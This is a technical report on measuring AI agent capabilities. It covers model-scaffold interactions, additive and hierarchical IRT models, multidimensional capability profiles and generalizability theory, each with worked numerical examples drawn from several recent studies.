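To find out where interactions come from, the study also built its own scaffold and removed one feature at a time. Without the planning tool, GPT-OSS-120B's score on the browser tasks fell by 18 points and its median run shrank from 176.5 turns to 63, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score didn't change. Another version hid the tools behind a search function. The models would find a tool and then call it directly by name, which that version rejected. In this version, GPT-OSS-120B lost accuracy on all four kinds of task. Qwen was as accurate as before on the clinical calculations but used three times as many tokens.

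### A share of 1.5% for the scaffold

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller scaffold effect. The researchers ran three models in two scaffolds on eight kinds of scientific work, such as identifying metal ions in a solution and planning chemical syntheses. One scaffold was a text-based ReAct loop, and the other used the model's built-in tool-calling format. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. The researchers concluded that the model determines what these agents can do.

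The researchers first gave each model exam questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires, and used item response theory (IRT) to estimate its abilities. They then fitted a regression that predicts the log-odds of success from those abilities, the scaffold, the domain, the difficulty level, the individual task and the length of the tool descriptions. The model's knowledge and reasoning abilities together accounted for 45.2% of the explained variance, which excludes luck in individual runs. Domain and difficulty level accounted for 32.5%, and individual tasks for 20.7%.

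The 1.5% from the scientific study isn't comparable with the 12% from the medical one, because it is a share of a total that includes differences in difficulty between domains and tasks. *MedicalHarness* removes most of those differences by averaging over tasks and analysing each kind of work separately. If the total includes only the main effects of model and scaffold, the scaffold's share is about 3% in the scientific study and 18% in the medical one. The remaining difference may reflect the choice of scaffolds, since the scientific study used two simple loops with identical tools and the medical study used five full products.

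A more serious problem is that the regression has no interaction between model and scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues tried eight versions of it. Some let the scaffold's effect vary by domain or difficulty level, but none let it vary by model. Their published scores suggest that it does. These are the averages over the 17 combinations of domain and difficulty level, with equal weight for each:

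| Model | ReAct | Tool calling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

GPT-OSS-120B scored higher with tool calling in 13 of the 17 combinations and lower in none. On one task type, building a model of a molecule on a catalyst's surface, its score rose from 0% to 100%. The other two models did slightly worse on average with tool calling, so the scaffold's effect averaged across models is small. If the variation in this table is split in the same way as in the medical grid, the model accounts for 77%, the scaffold for 5% and the interaction for 18%. The model still matters most, but whether GPT-4o or GPT-OSS-120B scores higher depends on the scaffold.

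Trouble with the text format is a plausible cause. Experts who reviewed the records of Claude's and GPT-4o's runs counted 100 syntax errors by GPT-4o in ReAct and 20 with tool calling.

### When some pairings are missing

Testing every model in every scaffold is expensive. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 for running one system on SWE-bench Verified, so testing five models in five scaffolds with three repeats would cost roughly $26,000 to $38,000. Most evaluators have to use whatever pairings someone has already run.

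The additive model described earlier can fill the gaps. It gives each model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$, each scaffold $s$ an ability $\theta_s$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $b_j$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{msj}}{1-p_{msj}} = \theta_m + \theta_s - b_j$$

Suppose nobody had run model B in scaffold 2 in the invented grid above, and that all the tasks are equally hard. The additive model predicts the missing score as follows:

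1. Scaffold 2 raises A from 50% to 80%, which is a rise in log-odds from 0 to 1.39. Scaffold 2 is therefore 1.39 stronger than scaffold 1.
2. B scores 10% in scaffold 1, which is −2.20 in log-odds.
3. Adding 1.39 gives −0.81, or about 31%.

The log-odds version assumes that scaffold 2 multiplies every model's odds of success by four. A's odds go from 1 to 4, and B's go from 1/9 to 4/9, which is a success rate of about 31%. Adding percentage points would have given B 40%.

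If the evaluator then runs B in scaffold 2 and it scores 55%, the score is about 1.0 higher in log-odds than predicted. On 100 tasks, a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck, so it would show an interaction between model and scaffold. On 10 tasks, B would succeed on five or more about one time in six even if the additive model were exactly right.

Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. If B had scored 40%, both models would have gained 30 points, so there would be no interaction in percentage points, but B would still have gained more than A in log-odds. If B had scored 31%, the two gains would have been equal in log-odds, but B would have gained fewer percentage points. The *MedicalHarness* shares use raw scores, so some of their interaction may just reflect models near the bottom of the scale. Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B, for example, scored close to zero on the browser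 tasks in every scaffold, so a bad scaffold could hardly lower its score.

### Which pairings connect the data

A graph can show whether a set of results can separate the models' effects from the scaffolds'. It has a dot for every model and every scaffold, and a line for every tested pairing. The effects are separable only if the lines connect all the dots into one network.

Suppose one team ran models A and B in scaffolds 1 and 2, and another ran models C and D in scaffolds 3 and 4, all on the same tasks. Each team can compare its own two models. But if predictions depend only on the sum of a model's ability and its scaffold's effect, adding 1 to the abilities of C and D and subtracting 1 from the effects of scaffolds 3 and 4 leaves every prediction the same. The data therefore can't show whether the second team had better models or better scaffolds. Running C in scaffold 1 would let us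 separate the two, if ability and scaffold effects really are additive.

Four models and four scaffolds need at least seven pairings to connect them. With exactly seven, the additive model can match every pairing's average perfectly, however strong the interactions are, so the fit is no evidence that the additive model is right. Its prediction for an eighth pairing can be wrong, so measuring that pairing tests the model. In the worked example, three pairings determined the effects, and the result for model B in scaffold 2 tested the prediction.

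Ge and colleagues used shared models and scaffolds to connect four coding leaderboards. The same system rarely appears on two leaderboards, but individual models and scaffolds often do. They had to leave out systems that combine several models or whose underlying model is undisclosed.

Of the 72 scaffolds in the combined data, 46 appeared only once, so each of these was connected to the rest of the data through a single model. The estimate for such a scaffold is essentially the system's ability minus the model's, so it also includes any effect of luck, careful prompt tuning or interaction between the model and scaffold in that one entry. Ge and colleagues warn that they can't estimate these scaffolds accurately, and that a scaffold seen once with a strong model tends to get a high estimate.

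Their ranking puts Claude Code 65th of the 72. That rank is based entirely on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds. On METR's tasks, the same model did equally well in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop, so the low rank may not apply to other tasks.

Bayesian software, which Ge and colleagues used, returns an estimate for every model and scaffold even when the data fall into separate groups, so missing connections are easy to overlook. The comparison between groups then comes from the prior, for example from an assumption that scaffolds are about equally good on average.

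### How well the sum predicts

To test the additive model, Ge and colleagues held out some systems whose model and scaffold each still appeared in the remaining data, but only in other pairings. They fitted the additive model to the remaining systems and used it to predict which tasks the held-out systems would solve.

They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that the method had assigned a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen successful attempt than to a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

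| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model plus scaffold minus difficulty | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| IRT fitted to all results, including the missing ones | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The baseline in the first row uses no information about the system, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. The additive model closes at least four fifths of the gap between that baseline and the last row, which is a practical ceiling. This is a strong result for untested pairings of model and scaffold, but it doesn't extend to new models or new scaffolds, because they have no estimate to add.

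AUC only measures whether the predictions are in the right order. A method may predict 31% for a system that scores 55% and still order that system's tasks correctly. A better test for interactions would compare predicted and actual success rates for each missing system.

AUC also barely distinguishes between different formulas for combining the model's ability with the scaffold's. Ge and colleagues tested several on randomly withheld results from SWE-bench Verified. Adding the two abilities scored 0.939. Using only the lower ability, which treats a system as only as good as its weaker part, scored 0.937, and so did using only the higher, although these formulas represent very different theories of how a scaffold helps. The score stayed at 0.939 when the researchers let each model have its own sensitivity to scaffolds, a simple kind of interaction. Interactions may be rare, or these data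 and this measure may be unable to detect them.

A second check used Terminal-Bench 2.0, which includes runs of many models in one scaffold, Terminus 2. Ge and colleagues estimated the models' abilities from those runs alone, then used the additive model to estimate them from all the runs. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.974.

They caution that this result may look better than it is. The full data had 38 models and 112 pairings, or about three scaffolds per model. With so few scaffolds per model, the additive model can fit the results closely even if its assumption is wrong. The two sets of estimates also share data, since the Terminus 2 runs make up about a third of the pairings.

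The correlation can also be high over a wide range of models even when the errors between similar models are sizeable. At a correlation of 0.974, the typical error is about 23% of the standard deviation of the abilities. If that standard deviation were 1.5 in log-odds, the typical error would be 0.34, or about 8 percentage points for a system at 50%. Estimates with errors of this size are good enough to tell an old model from a new one, but not to rank two competing flagship models.

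### Estimates from few runs

An evaluator who suspects interactions could estimate a separate one for every pairing. With only a few runs each, most of those estimates would be noise. Hierarchical Bayesian regression is a compromise between assuming no interactions and estimating every one independently. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software for it, developed at UK AISI. For models and scaffolds, the regression could be

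$$\ln\frac{p_{msj}}{1-p_{msj}} = \theta_m + \theta_s + \gamma_{ms} - b_j, \qquad \gamma_{ms} \sim \text{Normal}(0, \tau^2)$$

The second part treats the interactions $\gamma_{ms}$ as draws from a common bell curve centred on zero. The software estimates the curve's width $\tau$ along with everything else. If most pairings perform about as the separate model and scaffold effects predict, $\tau$ is small, and the regression gives a large interaction to any one pairing only when the evidence for it is strong.

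This is called *partial pooling*, because each estimate lies between a pairing's own result and the pattern of the group. In a simplified case with known uncertainties, the weight on the pairing's own result is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

where SE is the standard error of that result. Suppose a scaffold usually adds 0.5 in log-odds, and its true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.5. For one model it appears to add 2.0. With about ten runs in each scaffold, the standard error is about 1, so the weight is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.8. With ten times as many runs, the standard error is about 0.32, the weight is 0.71 and the estimate is 1.6.

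Partial pooling helps most when runs are few. If a system succeeds in all three of its runs, every bootstrap sample contains three successes, so the bootstrap gives a success rate of 100% with no uncertainty. A hierarchical regression with partial pooling uses the other systems' results to give a lower estimate with a wide interval. Luettgau and colleagues compare their framework with t-tests, the standard check for a difference between two averages. As a rule of thumb, t-tests need about 20 to 30 results per group, and they require a correction when an evaluator makes many comparisons.

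With plenty of data, t-tests and hierarchical regression give similar results. Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four question sets with between 257 and 3,498 questions each. Both methods put GPT-4o ahead on the same two sets.

Their other example is an agent evaluation on GAIA, with four models, several reasoning settings and ten runs per task. The regression estimates a separate effect of reasoning effort for each model at each level of difficulty, and an evaluator could estimate scaffold effects the same way. In these data, models solved most tasks either every time or never. Ten runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of ten tasks, and an analysis that treats them as equivalent will understate the uncertainty. The regression allows for this by giving each task its own success rate.

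The prior matters more when there are few groups or few runs. In an example with two domains, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts 95% probability on a standard deviation between domains below 0.2 in log-odds, which is about 5 percentage points around a score of 50%. With thousands of questions, the data outweighed the prior, and the estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. With ten runs per scaffold, the same prior would hide most real differences between scaffolds. Starace found scaffold gaps of up to 1.4 in log-odds on GAIA, and those gaps varied by model. An evaluator with two or three scaffolds should probably use a wider prior and check whether the conclusion changes under other priors.

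Luettgau and colleagues also propose concluding that two models perform equally well when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. I would be wary of applying this rule to scaffolds.

This rule is risky with small samples. If one scaffold's interval is 30% to 90% and another's is 58% to 62%, the first scaffold could still be much better or much worse. A safer method is to calculate an interval for the difference between the two scaffolds and check whether it excludes every difference large enough to matter.

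### Models trained for their own scaffolds

Ge and colleagues warn that the additive model may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds, because a model trained this way may gain an advantage in its own scaffold that other models don't have when they use it.

Such an advantage can distort the estimates for other models too. Suppose models X and Z are equally good, and X's own scaffold is no better than a neutral one, except that X gains 1 in log-odds there. The evaluator has these results:

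| | Neutral scaffold | X's own scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 50% | 73% |
| Model Z | untested | 50% |

The additive model attributes X's gain to the scaffold and assumes that Z gained as much. It therefore predicts that Z would score 27% in the neutral scaffold, but Z's true score there is 50%.

So far, there is little evidence that models do much better on average in their own developers' scaffolds. Arjmandi found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored within about a point of their usual results when moved to a neutral scaffold. *MedicalHarness* found that GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex on all four kinds of task. On the browser tasks, it scored 26% in Claude Code and zero in Codex. These results still conflict with the additive assumption, because a 26-point difference that other models don't share is an interaction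 between model and scaffold, whatever its cause.

The additive model is therefore most useful for filling in missing results among general-purpose scaffolds and for comparing models that are far apart. For a specialised model, the evaluator should run it in a neutral scaffold as well as its own, and run at least one other model in both. The evaluator can then estimate the interaction directly from these four pairings. If the specialised model has run only in its own scaffold, the additive model will count any advantage it has there as part of the specialised model's ability, and adding more tasks won't correct this.

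## How is a profile of several capabilities estimated?

A capability profile gives each test-taker several abilities rather than one. If each model had a single ability, the better of two models would be more likely to succeed at every task they attempted in the same scaffold, but real results often break this rule. For example, most people get nearly full marks on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and score close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many language models do the reverse. No single scale can rank people and these models correctly on both tests.

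Evaluators build profiles in two ways. They can use a statistical method to find dimensions in a table of results and then name those dimensions. Or they can choose the capabilities in advance, rate how much of each one every task requires, and work out a model's levels from the tasks it solves.

### Finding dimensions in the results

Multidimensional IRT extends the two-parameter formula to several abilities:

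$$P(m \text{ solves } j) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k a_{jk}\,\theta_{mk} - b_j\Big)$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is model $m$'s ability on dimension $k$, and the slope $a_{jk}$ determines how much that ability counts on task $j$. Suppose model A has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in reading, and model B has 0 in mathematics and 2 in reading. A word problem has a slope of 1 for mathematics, a slope of 0.5 for reading and a difficulty of 1. A's log-odds of solving it are 1, which is a 73% chance, and B's are 0, which is a 50% chance. On a comprehension task with the same difficulty and the two slopes swapped, B leads by the same amount.

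The results don't determine what the dimensions are. In this example, we could replace the two abilities with their average and half their difference. A then has the values 1 and 1, and B has 1 and −1, so the models are equally capable overall but have opposite strengths. If the word problem's slopes become 1.5 and 0.5, and the comprehension task's become 1.5 and −0.5, every prediction stays the same. To choose between the two descriptions, we need a further assumption, such as a ban on negative slopes, which would rule out the second one here.

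Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applies multidimensional IRT to the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions. The questions come from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, but the method was not given these categories. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. Most benchmarks followed the dimension that their designers intended, but scores on BBQ, the test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore mean that a model misread the passage.

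The profile also correctly predicted 79% of individual held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. Plain average scores, however, were slightly better for ranking models on held-out questions.

Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch and found the same two dimensions each time, so they are unlikely to be a fluke of the fitting procedure. But every repeat used the same 16 benchmarks, and because ten of them test safety, a safety dimension was always likely to emerge. Ai2 acknowledges that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions. The newest models in its analysis date from March 2025.

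The four-axis version of the ECI had much less data. It uses benchmark scores instead of individual answers, and only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker. At first, repeated runs of the software arrived at different sets of dimensions. The developers made them agree by adding two assumptions:

- Nine groups of people took part as test-takers, and some groups had to be at least as good as others on every dimension. For example, domain experts could not rank below skilled generalists.
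- Each new release in a model family was likely to improve on the one before, though the data could override this.

The developers named the dimensions after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (ARC-AGI), scientific knowledge and reasoning (GPQA and FrontierMath), agentic capabilities (SWE-Bench Pro) and legacy question answering (older tests such as BoolQ). This version predicted left-out scores much better than a single dimension did. But four of the ten final runs placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently on the agentic dimension.

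Some estimates in such a profile rest on almost no evidence. Nobody had run the main legacy tests on models released after mid-2024, so the estimates of the newest models' legacy abilities rely on the assumption that successive releases improve. A chart of the profile would show these estimates beside well-supported ones, and only the uncertainty intervals would distinguish them.

### How far does one general factor go?

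Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures for the results of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They checked how closely each structure reproduced the correlations between questions, and how well it predicted held-out answers. Four of the structures are the most informative:

| Structure | Misfit to the correlations (lower is better) | AUC on held-out answers (higher is better) |
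| --- | --- | --- |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| A separate factor for each benchmark, with correlations between them | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One general factor plus one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A general factor alone predicts answers well, but adding benchmark-specific factors improves both measures. Unrelated factors predict equally well but don't explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Hardy and colleagues therefore preferred the structure in which every question depends on the general factor and one benchmark-specific factor.

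The general factor rose steadily with model size. The factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, was almost unrelated to size but much higher in instruction-tuned models. One number may therefore be enough to rank models of very different sizes, but a profile is more useful for choosing between two models of similar size. The leaderboard covers older open models, many of them variants of the same few originals, so the relative importance of the general and specific factors could differ among current commercial models.

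Naming the specific factors after benchmarks is also risky. When Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Grouping questions by benchmark accounts for only part of the variation that the general factor leaves unexplained.

A closer look at one benchmark had a similar result. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed how 81 models responded to 398 prompts from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. They measured prediction error on held-out responses with log-loss, which punishes confident mistakes:

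| Statistical model | Log-loss (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| One dimension | 0.470 |
| One dimension, with a minimum success rate for each prompt | 0.322 |
| Two to ten dimensions found in the data | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three set dimensions, for direct, contextual and copyright requests | 0.258 |
| Seven set dimensions, for topics such as cybercrime | 0.255 |

One dimension is too few, but the data don't show how many there are. Any number from two to ten works equally well, and types of request predict almost as well as topics of harm. In the second row, giving the one-dimensional version a more flexible curve achieved about four fifths of the improvement that came from adding a second dimension. An evaluator who compares a version with several dimensions only to the simplest one-dimensional version may therefore infer capabilities that aren't there.

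### Defining the capabilities first

Dimensions derived from test results can also change when different models are tested. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wanted a set of abilities to measure that would stay the same as new models arrived. The supplement to the *Nature* version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies done a few months apart. One found three factors behind language models' scores and the other found only one, probably because they had sampled different models.

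Their own method, ADeLe, has four steps:

1. People write a rubric for each of 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each rubric has levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level.
2. GPT-4o applies the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
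3. The evaluator runs a model on all the questions and works out its success rate at each level of each demand. For level 3 of natural science, this includes only questions with a 3 for natural science and nothing higher than 3 for any other demand.
4. A falling S-shaped curve goes through those success rates. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions. Testing another model wouldn't change that number, though it could change an IRT estimate.

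The estimates still depend on which questions are used, because step 3 doesn't separate the demands completely. If a question has a 4 for both natural science and logical reasoning, it counts towards both curves, so a model that fails it through poor logic also gets a lower estimate for science. The curve is also fitted to an assumed point of zero success at level 20, which carries half the weight, so estimates of abilities above 5 depend a good deal on that assumption.

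Among the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues profiled, larger models had more knowledge, while models that reason before answering were better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. The reasoning models also did better at questions about other people's beliefs, though only about 300 questions tested that ability.

To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model to predict its successes from the demands. These are average AUCs, with a single overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o for comparison:

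| Information used | New questions from the same benchmarks | Entirely new benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All demand ratings, plus how hard the answer is to guess | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The detailed ratings clearly help, but their advantage halves on new benchmarks, where a profile would be most useful. The classifier also learns directly from the demands and never uses the 18 abilities. The table is therefore better evidence for the ratings than for the profiles.

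### Can a language model rate the demands?

GPT-4o rates the questions and is also one of the models under test, which looks circular. Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample of questions and agree on a level for each. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. When they replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, agreement was 0.83 and predictions were almost as accurate.

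They also checked whether GPT-4o tended to misjudge the questions it couldn't answer. The correlation between its failures and its disagreement with the human raters averaged −0.06 across the 18 demands, but ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 for single demands. The check therefore supports the ratings as a whole more strongly than the ratings for any one demand.

A deeper problem is that the rubrics describe what a task demands of people, and a language model may solve it some other way. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of programming, where people rely on planning and practised skill, while a model may match patterns from its training data. Better agreement between raters can't fix this problem. Fixing it requires a comparison with models' actual successes and failures, and the AUCs above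 are a first attempt at one.

### Estimating all the abilities together

ADeLe fits a separate curve for each demand. Measurement layouts, a method from Burden and colleagues, instead estimate all of a model's abilities at once from the demands of each task and whether the model succeeded at it. Prunty and colleagues used this method to profile six models from Google and OpenAI.

The researchers wrote rubrics for their own set of 18 capabilities and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate about 19,500 questions with them. The two models' ratings barely agreed for attention and for remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both capabilities. The ratings for many of the other 16 tended to rise and fall together across the questions, which makes those capabilities hard to tell apart, so the researchers merged the 16 into eight.

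For each capability that a question demands, the *margin* is the model's ability minus the demand. The method combines the margins into log-odds of success, then searches for the abilities that best explain the results. It gives a range of plausible values for each ability, which is wide where the questions provide little information about that ability.

All six profiles had a similar shape, with knowledge, language and social understanding at the top and reasoning about objects and actions near the bottom. The clearest difference between models was in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 and the next best model 2.37. The shared shape may partly come from the rubrics. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 in language is as demanding as level 4 in planning, so a model's higher number for language doesn't strictly mean it is better at language than at planning. Comparisons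 between models on the same capability don't have this problem.

The method was tested on simulated answers from 20 invented test-takers with known abilities, to see whether it could recover those abilities. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.92 for the shape of the profiles. For their overall level, it was only 0.12 when each test-taker had its own intercept (a constant in the log-odds), because raising all of a test-taker's abilities by 1 and lowering its intercept by 1 leaves every prediction the same. With one intercept shared by all test-takers, the correlation for the level rose to 0.98. The same formula was used to create and analyse the answers, so these simulations don't test whether it describes real tasks.

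### Can a strength offset a weakness?

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their approach with a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure because the task demands 4 of the second ability and the model has only 2. The model's third ability exceeds the demand by 3, but whether this makes up for the shortfall depends on how abilities combine.

In a *compensatory* task, one ability can stand in for another. For example, someone who struggles to recognise faces can still recognise a friend by voice. In a *non-compensatory* task, the weakest required ability limits performance. Someone who has never learned to use the pedals can't drive a car, however good their spatial reasoning is. The multidimensional IRT formula above is compensatory because it adds the abilities together.

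Prunty and colleagues use a *soft minimum*, which can behave either way:

$$z_j = \alpha - \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{K_j}\sum_{k} e^{-\tau m_{jk}}\Big)$$

Here $z_j$ is the log-odds of success, $\alpha$ the intercept, $m_{jk}$ the margin on capability $k$, and $K_j$ the number of capabilities the task demands. Capabilities with a demand of 0 drop out. When $\tau$ is close to 0, the result is the average margin. As $\tau$ grows, the result approaches the smallest margin.

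In the example, the task demands only the second and third abilities, with margins of −2 and +3. Take $\tau = 1$ and an intercept of 0. The two exponentials are $e^{2} = 7.39$ and $e^{-3} = 0.05$, and their average is 3.72. The logarithm of 3.72 is 1.31, so the log-odds are −1.31. Other values of $\tau$ change the prediction considerably:

| Rule | Log-odds | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
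| Average margin ($\tau$ near 0) | 0.50 | 62% |
| Soft minimum, $\tau = 1$ | −1.31 | 21% |
| Soft minimum, $\tau = 2$ | −1.65 | 16% |
| Smallest margin | −2.00 | 12% |

The formula averages over the demands, so adding a requirement that the model easily meets has the odd effect of making the task look easier. Without the easy third demand, the chance of success at $\tau = 1$ would be 12% instead of 21%.

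There is little evidence about which rule real tasks follow. Prunty and colleagues chose $\tau = 1$ because it recovered simulated abilities well. Using real answers, Zhou and colleagues calculated a chance of success for each demand and combined the chances with three kinds of average. An ordinary average, which lets strengths offset weaknesses, had an AUC of 0.741. A geometric average, which low values pull down further, had 0.738, and a compromise between the two had 0.757. These differences are small, and all three AUCs are far below the trained classifier's 0.84.

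A non-compensatory version of the four-axis ECI was also tried, but the software did not converge on an estimate. Whole-benchmark scores may be the wrong data for testing whether strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another, because a single benchmark mixes tasks that models would fail for different reasons.

### Does a tool raise an ability or remove a demand?

Prunty and colleagues tested models without tools or scaffolds, and they caution that a deployed agent could have a different profile. They say that software tracking objects in the background in effect supplies an ability the model lacks, and that a clear list of available actions lowers the demand on the model to work out what it can do.

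The two descriptions can fit the same result and still disagree about other tasks. Suppose a model has a quantitative ability of 2, and a calculator helps it with a multiplication that demands 3. The calculator may have raised the ability by 3 levels, or it may have removed the demand. In this invented example, nothing else about the tasks is difficult:

| Task | Demand | No calculator | If it raises the ability | If it removes the demand |
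| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply two four-digit numbers | 3 | 27% | 88% | near 100% |
| Multiply two twenty-digit numbers | 5 | 5% | 50% | near 100% |
| Find the flaw in a statistical argument | 4 | 12% | 73% | 12% |

Treating the calculator as extra ability is most misleading in the last row, because a calculator can't find the flaw in an argument. An evaluator who adds 3 to the model's quantitative ability would expect it to review statistics competently. The two descriptions also imply different results for weaker models. If the calculator removes the demand, a model with an ability of 0 does as well on the multiplications as a model with an ability of 2, whereas if it adds 3 levels to each model's ability, the stronger model still does better.

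To find out which description is more accurate, the evaluator can run a model with and without the tool on tasks at several levels of demand, including some where the tool doesn't help. If success with the tool no longer depends on the level of demand, the tool has removed that demand.

Similarly, on questions of fact, a search tool can remove the need to remember a date, but the model must still understand the page where the date appears. Tools also require other skills, such as writing a command in the right format. GPT-OSS-120B's poor results with text-based tool calls suggest that this skill can matter more than anything else.

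### A scaffold effect for each capability

The additive model in the previous section gives each scaffold one effect. A profile could have a separate effect for each capability. The following formula is an extension of the published models, and none of the studies in this section fits it to data. The margin of model $m$ in scaffold $s$ on task $j$ and capability $k$ becomes

$$m_{msjk} = \theta_{mk} + \beta_{sk} - (1 - r_{sjk})\,d_{jk}$$

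where $d_{jk}$ is the task's demand, $\beta_{sk}$ is the amount by which the scaffold raises the capability, and $r_{sjk}$ is the share of the demand that it removes, from 0 to 1. The soft minimum then combines the margins as before. The closest published analysis is probably that of Ríos-García and colleagues, who let a scaffold's effect vary by scientific domain but not by capability.

This extension could explain some of the interactions between models and scaffolds. Suppose a task demands 3 in planning and 3 in knowledge. Model P has 1 in planning and 4 in knowledge, and model K has the reverse. A scaffold that writes a plan adds 2 to planning for both of them:

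| | Model P, before and after | Model K, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft minimum, $\tau = 1$ | 20% → 59% | 20% → 21% |
| Average margin | 38% → 62% | 38% → 62% |

The scaffold gives both models the same help with planning. Under the soft minimum, P gains a lot and K almost nothing, because K still lacks the knowledge. In a regression with one ability per model, this difference would appear as an interaction, and the regression couldn't predict it for a third model. A profile could predict it if the evaluator had measured the third model's planning and knowledge. If strengths instead offset weaknesses, both models gain equally and there is no interaction.

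Fitting the extension would take much more data than fitting the additive model. With eight capabilities and five scaffolds, one of which serves as the zero point, there are 32 scaffold effects to estimate instead of four, not counting any demands that scaffolds remove. The tasks' demands must also vary independently enough to separate these effects. If every task with a high planning demand also has a high memory demand, an evaluator can't tell from the results which of the two a scaffold supports. An evaluator could begin with two scaffolds and one capability, such as planning, using tasks that differ widely in how much planning they demand and very little in anything else.

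## How reliable are model rankings when scaffolds differ?

Many evaluators need a ranking of models rather than a profile, and want to know whether the ranking would hold in scaffolds that nobody has tried. *Generalizability theory* is a method for estimating how well a ranking would hold up under a change in test conditions. Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced it in 1963. It suits tests such as essay exams, where a mark depends on the question and the examiner as well as the student.

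### Choosing what counts as error

*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the method with an invented writing test. The investigator first decides what to compare (the students) and which conditions are interchangeable (any suitable essay question and any qualified rater). A student's *universe score* is the average mark over all those questions and raters. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from differences in universe scores.

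In Brennan's example, universe scores have a variance of 0.25, and each student answers three questions marked by two raters. Some questions suit some students better, and some raters are harsher on particular students. These differences can change the students' order, and they produce an error variance of 0.09 after averaging. The reliability of the ranking is therefore 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. A hard question that lowers everyone's marks by the same amount affects who passes but not the ranking. Counting such shifts raises the error variance to 0.12 and lowers the reliability to 0.68.

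*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, by Hardy, Azam and colleagues, applies the theory to AI agents, with scaffolds in the role of the raters. If each model attempts the same $n_j$ tasks in each of $n_s$ scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{ms}^2/n_s + \sigma_{mj}^2/n_j + \sigma_e^2/(n_j n_s)}$$

All the variances are in log-odds. The first, $\sigma_m^2$, is the variance of the models' abilities, averaged over scaffolds and tasks. The interaction between models and scaffolds has variance $\sigma_{ms}^2$, models' strengths on particular tasks have variance $\sigma_{mj}^2$, and $\sigma_e^2$ is everything left over, including luck. For a ranking of systems, the formula becomes

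$$R_{\text{system}} = \frac{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{ms}^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{ms}^2 + (\sigma_{mj}^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2 + \sigma_e^2)/n_j}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between scaffolds and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ reflects scaffolds that help more on some tasks than on others. The scaffold and interaction variances are now in the numerator, because someone who buys a whole system benefits from both. In the formula for models, the interaction counts as error and the scaffold variance doesn't appear at all.

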